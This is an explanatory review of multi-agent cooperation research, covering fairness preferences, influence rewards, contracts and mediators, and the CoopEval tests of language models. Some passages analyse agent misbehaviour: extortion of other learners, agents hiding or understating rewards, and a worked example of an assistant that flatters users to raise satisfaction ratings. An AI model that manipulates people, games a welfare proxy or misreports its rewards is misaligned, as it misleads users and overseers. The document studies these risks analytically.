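Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, use a model of the other agent's moves instead of a model of its learning. Their agent predicts how the other will respond to each of its own actions, then imagines trading places. For its own action a, the other's action b and the predicted response b′, the agent calculates

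cooperative value = Q(s, a, b) + αQ(s, b′, a)

The second term is what the agent would expect to receive in the other's position, so the agent never needs to see the other's rewards. Their prisoner's dilemma has payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. If α = 1 and we ignore future rounds, an agent that expects its partner to cooperate values cooperating at 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting at 4 + 0 = 4. If it expects its partner to defect, it values cooperating at 0 + 4 = 4 and defecting at 1 + 1 = 2.

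An agent with this value therefore cooperates even with a defector. Against PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, it averaged 0.7 per round while its opponent averaged 3.7. So Morri and colleagues train a second policy, with the imagined value subtracted instead of added, and the agent switches between the two. It keeps a running total of how much worse off the other's actions have left it than cooperation would have. When the total passes a threshold, the agent defects for a fixed number of steps and then returns to cooperation.

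If each defection adds 3 and the threshold is 5, the agent tolerates one defection and punishes after the second. This makes it more forgiving than tit-for-tat.

With switching, the agent and a PPO opponent reached a joint payoff of 5.99 out of 6, compared with 2 for a pair of PPO agents. The result was the same whether the agent had practised beforehand or was still learning. This is strong evidence for the method in that game, where it is obvious what counts as defection.

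In CleanUp-Lite, a small grid world, apples grow only if an agent cleans a river, which earns no reward, and agents can disable each other with a "zap". The switching agent attempted about 60,000 zaps during training against PPO, compared with 11,000 when two purely cooperative agents played each other. Its joint payoff with PPO was 16, slightly below the purely cooperative version's 18, but the runs varied too much for the difference to mean much. Punishment seems less useful when the main difficulty is dividing up the work. The method handles only two players, because with more it is harder to direct a punishment at whoever defected.

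### Is shaping another learner manipulation?

Learning-aware agents get another agent to cooperate by changing what it learns. They do this for their own benefit, which we might call manipulation if a person did it.

The other agent's gain is not a sufficient defence, because the victim of the extorter described above also gains. The victim averages 1.8, compared with 1 from mutual defection, and cooperating is its best reply. But equal cooperation would give it 3, and it accepts less only because it adapts and the extorter doesn't.

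A better test is whether the shaping agent could accept the same treatment. Two forgiving tit-for-tat players do well together, while two extorters both do badly. By this test, Morri and colleagues' agent is cooperating when it punishes PPO in the prisoner's dilemma. It punishes only after defections, and the pair's joint payoff is close to 6, which is possible only if both agents nearly always cooperate and earn about 3 each. The agent that Weis and colleagues trained against a frozen opponent fails the test because it exploits a partner that can't learn to resist.

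The test for cooperation applies to what the agents do, so an overseer can't tell whether they cooperate by inspecting the learning algorithm. Weis and colleagues used the same method to produce both extortion and cooperation by changing only the opponent. An agent that learns to influence other learners might also learn to influence a person who corrects it, but these experiments don't test for that. A purely self-interested reward also doesn't favour an equal split over an extorted one when the agent can extort successfully.

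## Rewarding agents for fairness and for the welfare of others

A self-interested agent that can extort its partner has no reason to settle for an equal split. A designer can give it a reason by adding a social preference, a term in the agent's reward that depends on what others receive. The economists Fehr and Schmidt introduced the best-known formula in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999) to describe people, proposing that some dislike unequal outcomes and will give up money to avoid them.

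### Envy and guilt

For two players with payoffs x_A and x_B, player A's utility is

U_A = x_A − α · max(x_B − x_A, 0) − β · max(x_A − x_B, 0)

A loses α for each unit it is behind and β for each unit it is ahead. Researchers often call these weights envy and guilt. With more players, A averages each term over all the others. Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β and that β is below 1. At β = 0.5, a player who is ahead doesn't mind whether it keeps a dollar or gives it to the other player. At β = 1, it would be willing to throw the dollar away to reduce its lead.

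In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, exploiting a cooperator puts A ahead by 5, so it is worth 5 − 5β. Mutual cooperation is still worth 3. Exploitation therefore stops paying once β exceeds 0.4. But cooperating with a defector is worth −5α, and defecting against one is worth 1, so A should still defect against a defector however guilty or envious it is. With α = 1 and β = 0.6 for both players, the game becomes:

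| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | −5, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, −5 | 1, 1 |

This game has two stable outcomes, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If B cooperates with probability p, A does better by cooperating when

3p − 5(1 − p) > 2p + 1(1 − p)

which requires p to be above 6/7, or about 86%. Without envy, p would only have to be above 50%. Guilt makes mutual cooperation stable, while envy makes it harder to reach, because an envious player has more to lose if its partner defects. As with self-interested learners, knowing the rewards isn't enough to predict which outcome they will reach.

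Both players need enough guilt for mutual cooperation. If B is selfish, B defects whatever A does, so A's best reply is also to defect. But Fehr and Schmidt point out that if the players move in turn, a selfish player who moves first should cooperate with a fair-minded partner, who will then cooperate too.

### Guilty cleaners and envious police

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave inequity-averse preferences to deep reinforcement learning agents, which played two games, Cleanup and Harvest, in groups of five. Cleanup, like the smaller CleanUp-Lite, requires some agent to leave the apples and clean a river. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and never grow back in an area the agents have stripped. Agents in both games can also fine each other, which takes 1 from the reward of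 the agent that imposes the fine and 50 from the target's.

The formula needed one change, because agents in these games collect rewards at different times. An agent that ate an apple a moment before its neighbour would otherwise feel guilt and then envy over nothing. Hughes and colleagues instead compared running totals that fade:

new total = γλ × old total + reward

where γ is the discount factor and λ is a further setting that controls the fading. Every agent could see every other agent's total.

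The best results came from α = 5 and β = 0.05. This β isn't comparable to the 0.4 needed in the prisoner's dilemma, because here the guilt from a single reward builds up over many steps. Suppose the totals shrink by 5% per step, and one agent eats an apple while the others eat nothing. The apple keeps that agent ahead by 1, then 0.95, then 0.9025 and so on, which adds up to 20. At β = 0.05, the total guilt penalty is 1, as much as the apple was worth.

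In Cleanup, when all five agents had guilt, two of them cleaned consistently and the group collected far more apples than selfish learners did. The agents soon discovered cleaning because it is the quickest way for a guilty agent to help the others catch up. Guilt helped only when most of the group had it. Envy didn't help, since fining a lazy neighbour doesn't teach it to clean.

In Harvest, the results were reversed. Guilt in all five agents helped only a little, while envy helped a lot even when only one agent had it. The envious agent fined the others for eating too many apples. If totals fade by 5% per step, envy over one apple eaten by a rival reduces the reward of an agent with α = 5 by about 25 in total, while issuing a fine reduces it by only 1. However, the group lost a large part of its reward to fines.

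Hughes and colleagues argue that both preferences help because they act as an early warning. The damage from overeating comes much later, when an agent can't easily connect it with its own actions, but the gap in rewards appears immediately. They tested this by delaying the guilt and envy signals, and the benefits disappeared, which is good evidence for their explanation.

Envy can also make agents destructive. In a small test with two agents in separate rooms, the one with fewer apples could press a button that destroyed its neighbour's apples. Envious agents pressed it, although they gained no apples. A designer who adds envy so that agents will police one another therefore also gets agents that will sometimes harm others just because they have more.

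### Aiming for a share

Social value orientation, a measure from psychology, describes how a person prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a target angle for each agent:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

U = own reward − w · |target angle − θ|

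A selfish agent has a target angle of 0°, an agent that wants equal shares has 45°, and an altruist has 90°. If an agent earns 8 while the others average 2, its actual angle θ is arctan(2/8), or about 14°. If its target is 45°, the gap is 31°, and its reward falls by w times that gap.

The angle depends only on how the group divides its rewards, not on how large they are. An altruist that earns nothing has an angle of 90° whether the others average 1 or 100. Such an agent is rewarded for having a small share, which isn't quite the same as being rewarded when the others do well.

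McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents that met in groups of five. In some populations every agent had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. Equality runs from 0, when one agent gets everything, to 1, when all agents get the same amount.

| Population | Harvest: total reward | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
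| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The uniform altruists earned a high total reward but distributed it very unequally. Even when every agent wants the others to have the rewards, some agents must eat the apples to earn any. Most of the altruists did the unrewarded work, and a few specialised in collecting. An overseer who looked only at total reward in Harvest would have chosen this population, even though most of its members received very little.

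McKee and colleagues conclude that mixed populations do better when equality is taken into account. In Harvest, the median agent earned 27.8 in the mixed populations and 15.8 in the uniform ones; in Cleanup, the figures were 14.4 and 4.2. But they trained no uniform population with a 75° target, so the best mixed populations differed from the altruists in their average target as well as in their variety. The two kinds of population share an average target only at 45°, where the differences in total reward were small compared with the variation between runs. I think the results show fairly clearly that extreme altruism is a poor target, but they are much weaker evidence that variety itself helps.

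An agent's target predicted its behavior. In one mixed population for each game, agents with higher targets cleaned more pollution and were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch. They also stayed farther apart, which spread the harvesting over more patches. Overall, agents behaved somewhat more selfishly than their targets called for, so an overseer could use the targets to rank agents by generosity but not to predict exactly how they would share.

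Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, found that agents with different targets for splitting reward between themselves and others learned usefully different policies in several kinds of dilemma. An agent that learned its best response to this mixed group coped better with unfamiliar partners, but only in some situations.

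### Generosity and equality together

Wanting others to do well and wanting equal shares are separate motives, and a designer can reward both. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, used a formula that economists apply to goods that partly substitute for each other:

U = (α · R_self^ρ + (1 − α) · R_other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R is each agent's return, so the formula depends on future rewards rather than past ones. Here α measures selfishness, not envy. The formula is an ordinary weighted average at ρ = 1, and lower values of ρ penalise inequality more.

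In Cleanup, Wei and colleagues used α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. With these settings, an agent values a split of 5 each at 5, and getting 8 while its partner gets 2 at only 3.2. It values getting 2 while its partner gets 8 at 5.5, so it is generous enough to prefer being well behind its partner to being equal.

Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents on a hard version of Cleanup in which half of all cleaning attempts failed. Both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs, compared with two of ten for agents with envy and guilt. In pairs that maximised their combined reward, one agent cleaned and the other ate in every run, and the pairs collected about 42% less than Wei and colleagues' agents. The advantage was smaller on the normal version, where both agents cleaned in six runs, compared with three.

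More generosity led to more cleaning, and more concern for equality led the agents to divide the cleaning more evenly. This fits the altruists' results in Harvest, where generosity alone produced a lot of reward and little equality. But pairs are much easier than groups of five, because each agent has to connect its actions with only one partner's rewards. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that others' rewards are often unrelated to an agent's actions, and that this noise slows learning.

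### Rewarding influence

All these designs require agents to see each other's rewards, which is rarely possible outside a game. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by rewarding an agent for changing what others do. Agent A compares B's policy given A's actual action with B's average policy over all the actions A might have taken:

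influence = KL(B's policy given A's action ‖ B's average policy)

Suppose A moves half the time, and B turns left 90% of the time if A moves and 10% if A stays still. B's average policy is to turn left half the time, so moving earns A an influence of 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If B ignored A, the influence would be 0.

In one Cleanup run, the agent rewarded for influencing others learned to move only when chasing an apple and to stand still otherwise. Its neighbours could tell from its movements whether there were apples outside their view. Nobody had rewarded it for sharing this information, but it could influence the others only if they could learn something useful from its movements.

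In another version, agents sent messages, and in a third, each agent learned a model of how the others would respond. Influence raised the group's reward in all three versions. Agents that learned these models also scored above the 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest that Hughes and colleagues had reached, although the agents could see others' actions but not their rewards. These results come from the best settings that Jaques and colleagues tried, with five runs each.

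Rewarding an agent for influencing others does not account for their welfare. A robot standing in a doorway, for example, has a great deal of influence over people who want to get through. Jaques and colleagues accept that influence isn't always cooperative, but argue that messages are a safer form of it because the listener can ignore them. In their experiments, the agents most influenced by messages also tended to collect more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. However, being able to ignore messages protects listeners only when contact is repeated, since they must hear some lies before they learn to ignore a liar. I would be reluctant to use this reward for an agent that deals with people, because the agent would be rewarded for changing their behaviour whether or not they are better off.

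### Whether people have these preferences

Fairness preferences would be a more promising design if they helped explain how people cooperate. The best-known evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other player, the responder, rejects the offer. A selfish responder should accept any positive amount. But according to Fehr and Schmidt, responders often reject low offers, most proposers offer 40% to 50%, and almost none offer less than 20%.

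Envy explains the rejections. A responder offered a share s below one half has a utility of s − α(1 − 2s) from accepting and 0 from rejecting, so they reject if

s < α/(1 + 2α)

With α = 1, this means any offer below a third.

Brain imaging gives some support to both terms. In 2003, Sanfey and colleagues scanned responders during ultimatum games over $10. Unfair offers produced more activity in the anterior insula, an area that also responds to pain and disgust, and the activity was stronger when responders went on to reject the offer. In 2010, Tricomi and colleagues gave a $50 bonus to one randomly chosen member of each pair, then scanned both as they considered further payments. In reward areas of the brain, participants without the bonus responded more to money for themselves, while those with the bonus responded more to money for their partner. Participants had no opportunity to impress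 or punish their partner, so the result is hard to explain as strategy. It doesn't show that those with the bonus would have given up any of their own money.

Sanfey and colleagues also found that people rejected unfair offers from other people more often than the same offers from a computer, so people seem to respond to intentions as well as outcomes. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that intentions matter but left them out to keep their formula simple. Agents that use the formula therefore can't tell a neighbour who took too much from one who was lucky.

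*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates of these preferences from 40 articles. The average was 0.467 for envy and 0.331 for guilt, with a 95% interval of 0.266 to 0.396 for guilt. That interval lies just below the 0.4 needed for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma above. At β = 0.331, exploiting a cooperator is worth about 3.3, while cooperating is worth 3. Correcting for publication bias raises the average for guilt to 0.400, exactly at the threshold. Estimates vary widely, so many people must be well above the threshold, but a designer who gave every agent the average person's guilt might get no cooperation at all.

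Fairness can also work against cooperation when people start out unequal. In *Guilt and Fairness*, Stringhi (2026) studied a game in which one player decides whether to trust another, who then decides whether to share the proceeds. When Stringhi doubled what the first player started with, the frequency of sharing fell from 44.1% to 20.3%, as we would expect if players were envious, because sharing with someone richer leaves the sharer further behind. The agents in Cleanup and Harvest all started equal, so those results are weak evidence about groups in which one agent's role earns more reward.

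People share fear with other animals, but may not share a dislike of unfairness with them. In *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, Ritov, Völter and colleagues pooled experiments in which animals could accept or reject unequal rewards, and found no sign of such a dislike.

### Learning to be selfish

The main dispute about human behavior concerns public goods games. Each player decides how much to pay into a common pot, and every dollar in the pot returns, say, 50 cents to each of four players. The group gains from each dollar contributed, but the contributor loses 50 cents. People typically contribute a good deal at first and then less and less. In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt reviewed, 73% of the 1,042 participants contributed nothing in the last round.

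On the fairness account, fair-minded players stop contributing when others take advantage of them. In the four-player game, anyone whose guilt parameter β is below 0.5 never contributes, and one such player is enough to make the others stop. Fehr and Schmidt assume that 40% of people have a β above 0.5. The chance that all four players do is then 0.4⁴, or under 3%, so nearly every group should end up contributing nothing.

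In 2015, Burton-Chellew, Nax and West proposed the simpler explanation that people may contribute at first because they misunderstand the game, and then learn which choices earn them more money. They compared three versions of the game. In the first, participants entered numbers that earned them money, without knowing they were in a group. The second gave the standard instructions, and the third also showed participants how their contributions benefited the others. A rule of learning from one's own payoffs explained people's choices better than rules that gave weight to others' earnings. People also stopped matching each other's contributions when they could see the consequences more clearly, which is the opposite of what the fairness account predicts.

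If this is right, people in these games behave much like the independent learners that drift into defection. This is a strong objection to using public goods games as proof of social preferences, but a much weaker one against the ultimatum game, where a responder who rejects money can hardly be confused about which choice pays more. Fehr and Charness (2024) review evidence from a wide range of experiments and from workplaces, and conclude that a large majority of people have some kind of social preference. I think most people probably do care what others get, but their contributions in early rounds overstate how much.

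A related claim is that people cooperate instinctively and have to think before acting selfishly. In 2012, Rand, Greene and Nowak reported that people who had to decide within ten seconds contributed more than people who had to wait. In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated the key experiment and found a difference of −0.37 percentage points, effectively zero. About two thirds of the participants under time pressure had missed the deadline. When the laboratories excluded everyone who broke the time limits, as the original analysis had, the difference was about 10 points. But these exclusions undid the random assignment, since people who answer quickly may differ from those who don't.

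In a 2016 meta-analysis, Rand reported that intuition had an overall positive effect on cooperation. Kvarven and colleagues (2020) then combined 82 experiments and found a smaller effect, with no reliable effect left when they excluded six experiments that told people to rely on their emotions. Intuition may still increase cooperation in some settings, but the evidence is too weak to support designing agents that cooperate by reflex and calculate only later.

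### Facing an exploiter

A plain altruist's reward is its own payoff plus w times its partner's. Against a cooperator, its reward is 3 + 3w for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so it cooperates if w is above ⅔. Against a defector, its reward is 5w for cooperating and 1 + w for defecting, so it cooperates if w is above ¼. An agent with w = 0.8 therefore cooperates with everyone, and a selfish partner will defect in every round, getting a payoff of 5 and leaving the agent with 0. An agent with w = 0.5 exploits cooperators but cooperates with defectors.

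The agent with α = 1 and β = 0.6 does better here because it dislikes being behind. Once it expects its partner to defect, it defects too and gets 1. Agents with only guilt lack this protection. Hughes and colleagues describe theirs as "quite exploitable", since a selfish agent can eat the apples that guilty agents have allowed to grow. Wei and colleagues' agents are also vulnerable because they tend not to punish free riders.

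An exploiter that can hide its rewards is harder to handle, because guilt depends on what the agent sees and a partner that appears poor will get more help. In Hughes and colleagues' games, the software reported every agent's rewards correctly. Agents that belong to different companies would have a reason to understate their rewards.

### Measuring welfare wrongly

Even with honest partners, the designer may measure payoffs incorrectly. Suppose the agent with α = 1 and β = 0.6 sees its partner's payoffs multiplied by k. If k is above 1, mutual cooperation appears to give the agent 3 and its partner 3k, so its value to the agent is 6 − 3k. Exploiting a cooperator is worth 2 whatever k is, because the partner gets nothing. Cooperation therefore breaks down once k passes 4/3, because the agent is penalized for a disadvantage that does not exist. Underestimates are safer here, and cooperation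 can survive until k falls below about 0.44.

In a game, an apple is worth 1 to every player, but an agent's reward and a person's wellbeing have no common unit. An error of a third in comparing them would therefore be easy to make and hard to notice.

Using a proxy for welfare can be worse, because a stronger preference then does more damage. Suppose an assistant can help a user at a cost of 1 to itself, or flatter the user at a cost of 2. Helping improves the user's life by 3, and flattery makes it worse by 1. The designer measures welfare by satisfaction ratings, which go up by 3 for help and 4 for flattery. With a weight w on the user's measured welfare, the assistant's options are worth:

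helping: 3w − 1

flattering: 4w − 2

doing nothing: 0

The assistant does nothing when the weight w is below ⅓, helps when w is between ⅓ and 1, and flatters when w is above 1. A designer who saw it helping at w = 0.8 and raised w above 1 to make it more caring would make it harmful instead.

A flawed measure of welfare creates the same weakness as a cost budget that leaves out a kind of harm, but it gives the agent more reason to exploit the flaw. An agent under a budget has no reason to look for harms the designer forgot, unless they happen to increase its reward. An agent with a social preference earns reward by raising measured welfare, so it has a direct reason to find actions that raise the measurement without helping anyone. Concern for equality offers some protection, because the agent gains nothing from raising one person's score far above the rest, but it doesn't help if the measurement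 is wrong for everyone in the same way.

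## Punishment, reputation, payments and contracts

An agent with a social preference cooperates because its designer has changed its objective. A designer can also leave the agents selfish and change the rules of their interaction so that cooperating increases their own rewards. This avoids having to measure anyone's welfare, but someone must observe what the agents do and enforce the rules.

### A fine for defecting

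Suppose two agents face the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and both accept a contract under which a defector pays a fine f to the other agent. If both defect, the fines cancel out. With f = 3, the game becomes:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

A now gets 3 by cooperating, whatever B does, and at most 2 by defecting. With a fine of f, A gets 3 by cooperating against a cooperator and 5 − f by defecting, so cooperating is better if f is above 2. Against a defector, A gets f by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperating is better if f is above 1. A fine above 2 therefore makes cooperating better in both cases. If the fine is between 1 and 2, each agent does best by doing the opposite of the other.

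The agents with envy and guilt had to be at least 86% sure that their partner would cooperate before cooperating was the better choice. Under this contract, an agent doesn't need any belief about its partner. An overseer can therefore predict cooperation knowing only that the agents seek more reward and understand the contract.

The calculation assumes perfect enforcement. If the enforcer fines a defector with probability q, and mistakenly fines a cooperator with probability e, cooperating with a cooperator pays only if

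3 − ef > 5 − qf, or (q − e)f > 2

An enforcer that catches 80% of defections and wrongly fines 10% of cooperators needs a fine above 2.86. If it catches only half of defections, it needs a fine above 5.

### Who has to observe what

Contracts are one of several ways to make defection costly, and each needs different information.

| Mechanism | Who must observe what | Who enforces it | What can become stable |
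|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment by peers | Agents see who defected | Agents, at their own cost | Cooperation, while others are willing to punish |
| Reputation | Agents see a new partner's record | Future partners, by defecting | Cooperating with agents in good standing |
| Payments between agents | Agents see each other's actions or rewards | The agents that owe the payments | Cooperation, if payments outweigh the temptation |
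| Mediator | The mediator sees who has delegated | The mediator, by acting for them | Delegating to it |
| Binding contract | An enforcer sees every action the contract names | The enforcer, by moving rewards | Whatever the contract makes most profitable |

Suppose A can give up 1 unit of reward to reduce B's by 3. The threat should deter B, who gains only 2 by defecting. But once B has defected, a selfish A that won't meet B again does better by not punishing. In a group, each member does better if someone else does the punishing. Each punishment also destroys 4 units of reward, whereas the contract's fine moves 3 from one agent to the other.

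With reputation, future partners do the punishing, but they may find an agent's record hard to interpret. If agent C sees only that agent A defected last time, C can't tell whether A exploited a cooperator or punished a defector. If C guesses wrong and defects, C's own record gets worse, and one defection can spread through the group. To judge A fairly, C needs to know the record of A's earlier partner, and judging that record requires the records of that partner's earlier partners, and so on.

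A mediator announces its plan in advance. If both agents delegate their decision to it, it cooperates for both, and if only one does, it defects for that agent. When B delegates, A gets 3 by delegating and at most 1 by acting for itself. When B doesn't, the mediator defects for A, which is A's best choice anyway, so delegating is never worse for A. The mediator needs very little information, but the agents have to give it control over their actions.

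### Six language models in four dilemmas

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared repetition with the same partner, reputation, mediation and contracts. The six language models, each told to maximise its own points, were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning.

The models played a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a traveller's dilemma and a trust game. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each gain by slightly undercutting the other's price, which pushes both towards the lowest price. In the trust game, one player chooses how much to invest with another, who can share the returns.

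Under repetition and reputation, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and the models saw records of the last three rounds. One version of reputation showed only the partner's own games, and the other also showed the records of the partner's past partners. For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a design and the players voted on the proposals. Each player then chose whether to delegate to the winning mediator or, in the contract case, whether to accept the winning contract.

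Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can make cooperation stable among purely self-interested players. Repetition and reputation require a high enough chance of another round, and the strongest result for reputation also requires the fuller records. In practice, the mechanisms differed greatly. The table converts average payoffs to a scale where 0% is what players would get if everyone defected and 100% is what they would get if everyone cooperated.

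| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Reputation, partner only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 69% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

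Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected. Contracts had their clearest advantage in the public goods game, where a player who withholds cooperation to punish one free rider also hurts everyone else. Each combination of models played only three times, so the averages are much more reliable than the results for any one combination.

Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. Average payoffs rose to 99% of the cooperative level under repetition and to about 100% under mediation and contracts, but fell to 2% with no mechanism. They couldn't do this calculation for reputation. The results are good evidence that competition need not undermine cooperation when the rules reward cooperation. But part of the improvement came from weaker models dropping out, such as GPT-4o, which reached only 24% under mediation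 in the original mix. An overseer who can't choose which agents take part would probably see results closer to the figures in the table.

Reputation worked poorly partly because the models misused the records. They cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected. Adding the records of past partners, which the theory requires, made cooperation slightly worse. Shorter records tended to help, which suggests that the models had trouble using long ones. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

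Contracts also sometimes failed. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 under contracts, less than the 1 it would have received if everyone had defected, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. These figures varied a lot between repetitions, but they show that a contract can raise the group's total while leaving one member worse off. Even a well-designed rule doesn't guarantee the expected choice, since GPT-4o sometimes recognised that one action was always better and still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

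Agents can also still fail to cooperate under the theorem, because if every agent expects the others to reject the contract and defect, doing the same is a best reply. In the experiments, the software carried out every payment and every mediator's plan perfectly, so they tested only whether agents choose well under rules that are always carried out.

### Payments that keep up with the rewards

The fine of 3 stops working if the stakes rise. When every payoff is ten times as large, defecting against a cooperator gains 20, and the fine must be above 20 to deter it. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, study this problem in learning agents that reward or penalise each other. One earlier method, MATE, has agents exchange tokens of a fixed value x, which must satisfy

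x ≥ max(P − S, (T − R)/3)

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, x must be at least 1, and after a tenfold increase it must be at least 10. Their own method, DRIVE, calculates the payment from the rewards themselves:

1. An agent whose latest outcome is at least as good as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one.
3. The agent adds the lowest reply it receives to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest reply it has sent from its own.

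Suppose a defector reports 5 to a neighbour it has exploited in every round, whose average payoff is therefore 0. The neighbour replies with −5, which swaps their payoffs, leaving the defector with 0 and the neighbour with 5. Cooperating now earns more than defecting, both against a cooperator (3 versus 0) and against a defector (5 versus 1). The same holds if every payoff is ten times as large.

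An agent loses much less reward for an occasional defection. If the neighbour has averaged about 3 so far, the reply is about −2 and the defector keeps about 3, roughly what it would have received by cooperating. Altmann and colleagues use the neighbour's average so that the method responds more to systematic exploitation than to a single unlucky result.

The experiments tested DRIVE in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two versions of a coin-collecting game and a 12-agent version of Harvest, with 20 runs each. When rewards stayed the same, MATE cooperated about as well as DRIVE in the three larger games. When rewards grew steadily, shrank or jumped in steps, DRIVE was barely affected, while MATE usually cooperated much less and sometimes did worse than agents with no incentives. When rewards oscillated, DRIVE's cooperation dipped as they approached zero and then recovered. These tests changed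 every agent's rewards in the same way, so they don't show what would happen if only one agent's sensor drifted.

DRIVE needs no central enforcer, but it relies on honest reports. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could send a false reply and impose an undeserved penalty. Because DRIVE takes the lowest reply, one false reply can outweigh any number of honest ones. A defector can also avoid a penalty for a while by not reporting its reward, and if no agent follows the protocol, they all revert to ordinary learning. The payments exist only in the rewards from which the agents learn, so a company that owned one of the agents could leave them out.

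### Dividing a common pool

An institution can also influence cooperation by deciding how to divide what the group produces. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) simulated 50 individuals linked in a network. Each individual has a pool that it shares with its neighbours. Cooperators contribute to the pools they belong to, each pool grows by half up to a limit, and a planner divides the result. Individuals tend to copy neighbours who are doing better, and those who become too poor can't contribute.

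When the pool was divided equally, cooperation and wealth both fell to nearly zero. In a pool with five members, a contribution of 1 grows to 1.5, but the contributor gets back only 0.3 of it. In one type of random network, equal division even produced almost complete inequality, because a very few individuals kept something and everyone else had nothing.

When shares are proportional to contributions, the contributor gets back the whole 1.5. But defectors receive nothing, run out of resources and can never contribute again, even if they come to want to. Cooperation settled at about 50%, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65, where 0 means equal wealth and values near 1 mean that one individual has almost everything.

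Oin and colleagues trained a neural network planner to choose the shares. In networks with a few highly connected individuals, the planner brought cooperation close to 100% with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3. Training was fragile, and all eight runs failed when the planner had to learn from scratch. Seven of eight succeeded when it began by imitating three hand-written rules.

They then approximated the planner's choices with a table of weights that depend on how many neighbours the pool's owner has and how rich the pool's members are. Pools around poorly connected individuals sometimes leave extra for the owner, pools around moderately connected ones mostly reward contributions, and pools around the best connected share more equally when their members are rich. On new networks, over 20,000 steps instead of the 200 used in training, the neural planner's results got worse in two of the four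 network types, while the table kept cooperation high in all four.

This is encouraging for an overseer, who can inspect and edit a table much more easily than a neural network. But the simulated individuals only copied successful neighbours. They couldn't hide wealth or cut links to qualify for a better share, as people or more capable agents might.

### What people do with the power to punish

Fehr and Gächter (2002), in *Altruistic punishment in humans*, had people play six rounds of a public goods game without punishment and six in which they could pay to reduce another player's earnings. Contributions fell without punishment and rose with it. Players knew they would never meet the same person twice, so a punisher who turned a defector into a cooperator benefited only strangers. Gächter and Herrmann (2008), in *Reciprocity, culture and human cooperation*, review many similar experiments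 and conclude that many people are willing to cooperate and to punish others.

This shows that the power to punish can sustain cooperation among those willing to use it. The result doesn't carry over to selfish agents, which would have no motive to punish.

Brain imaging is consistent with the idea that people find punishing rewarding in itself, though it doesn't prove that they enjoy it. De Quervain and colleagues (2004), in *The neural basis of altruistic punishment*, scanned people who had trusted another player with money and received nothing back. They could impose either a real fine or a symbolic one that cost the other player nothing. Real fines produced more activity in the dorsal striatum, a region involved in processing rewards from goal-directed actions. All the participants were men, according to Scientific American. *Beyond revenge*, a later imaging study (2010), also found punishment-related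 activity in reward regions, both in people who had been wronged and in people punishing on someone else's behalf.

Copying this motive into an agent would be risky. Suppose punishing lowers the agent's reward by 1 and the designer adds 1.5 for each punishment. The agent then gains 0.5 every time it punishes, whether or not the target did anything wrong. To avoid this, the reward has to depend on a separate judgment of guilt. People seem to judge guilt partly separately from deciding how severe a punishment should be. In *The Neural Correlates of Third-Party Punishment* (Buckholtz et al., 2008), people set sentences for imagined crimes. Activity in brain regions linked to emotion predicted the size of the punishment, while activity in part of the prefrontal cortex distinguished cases by the offender's responsibility.

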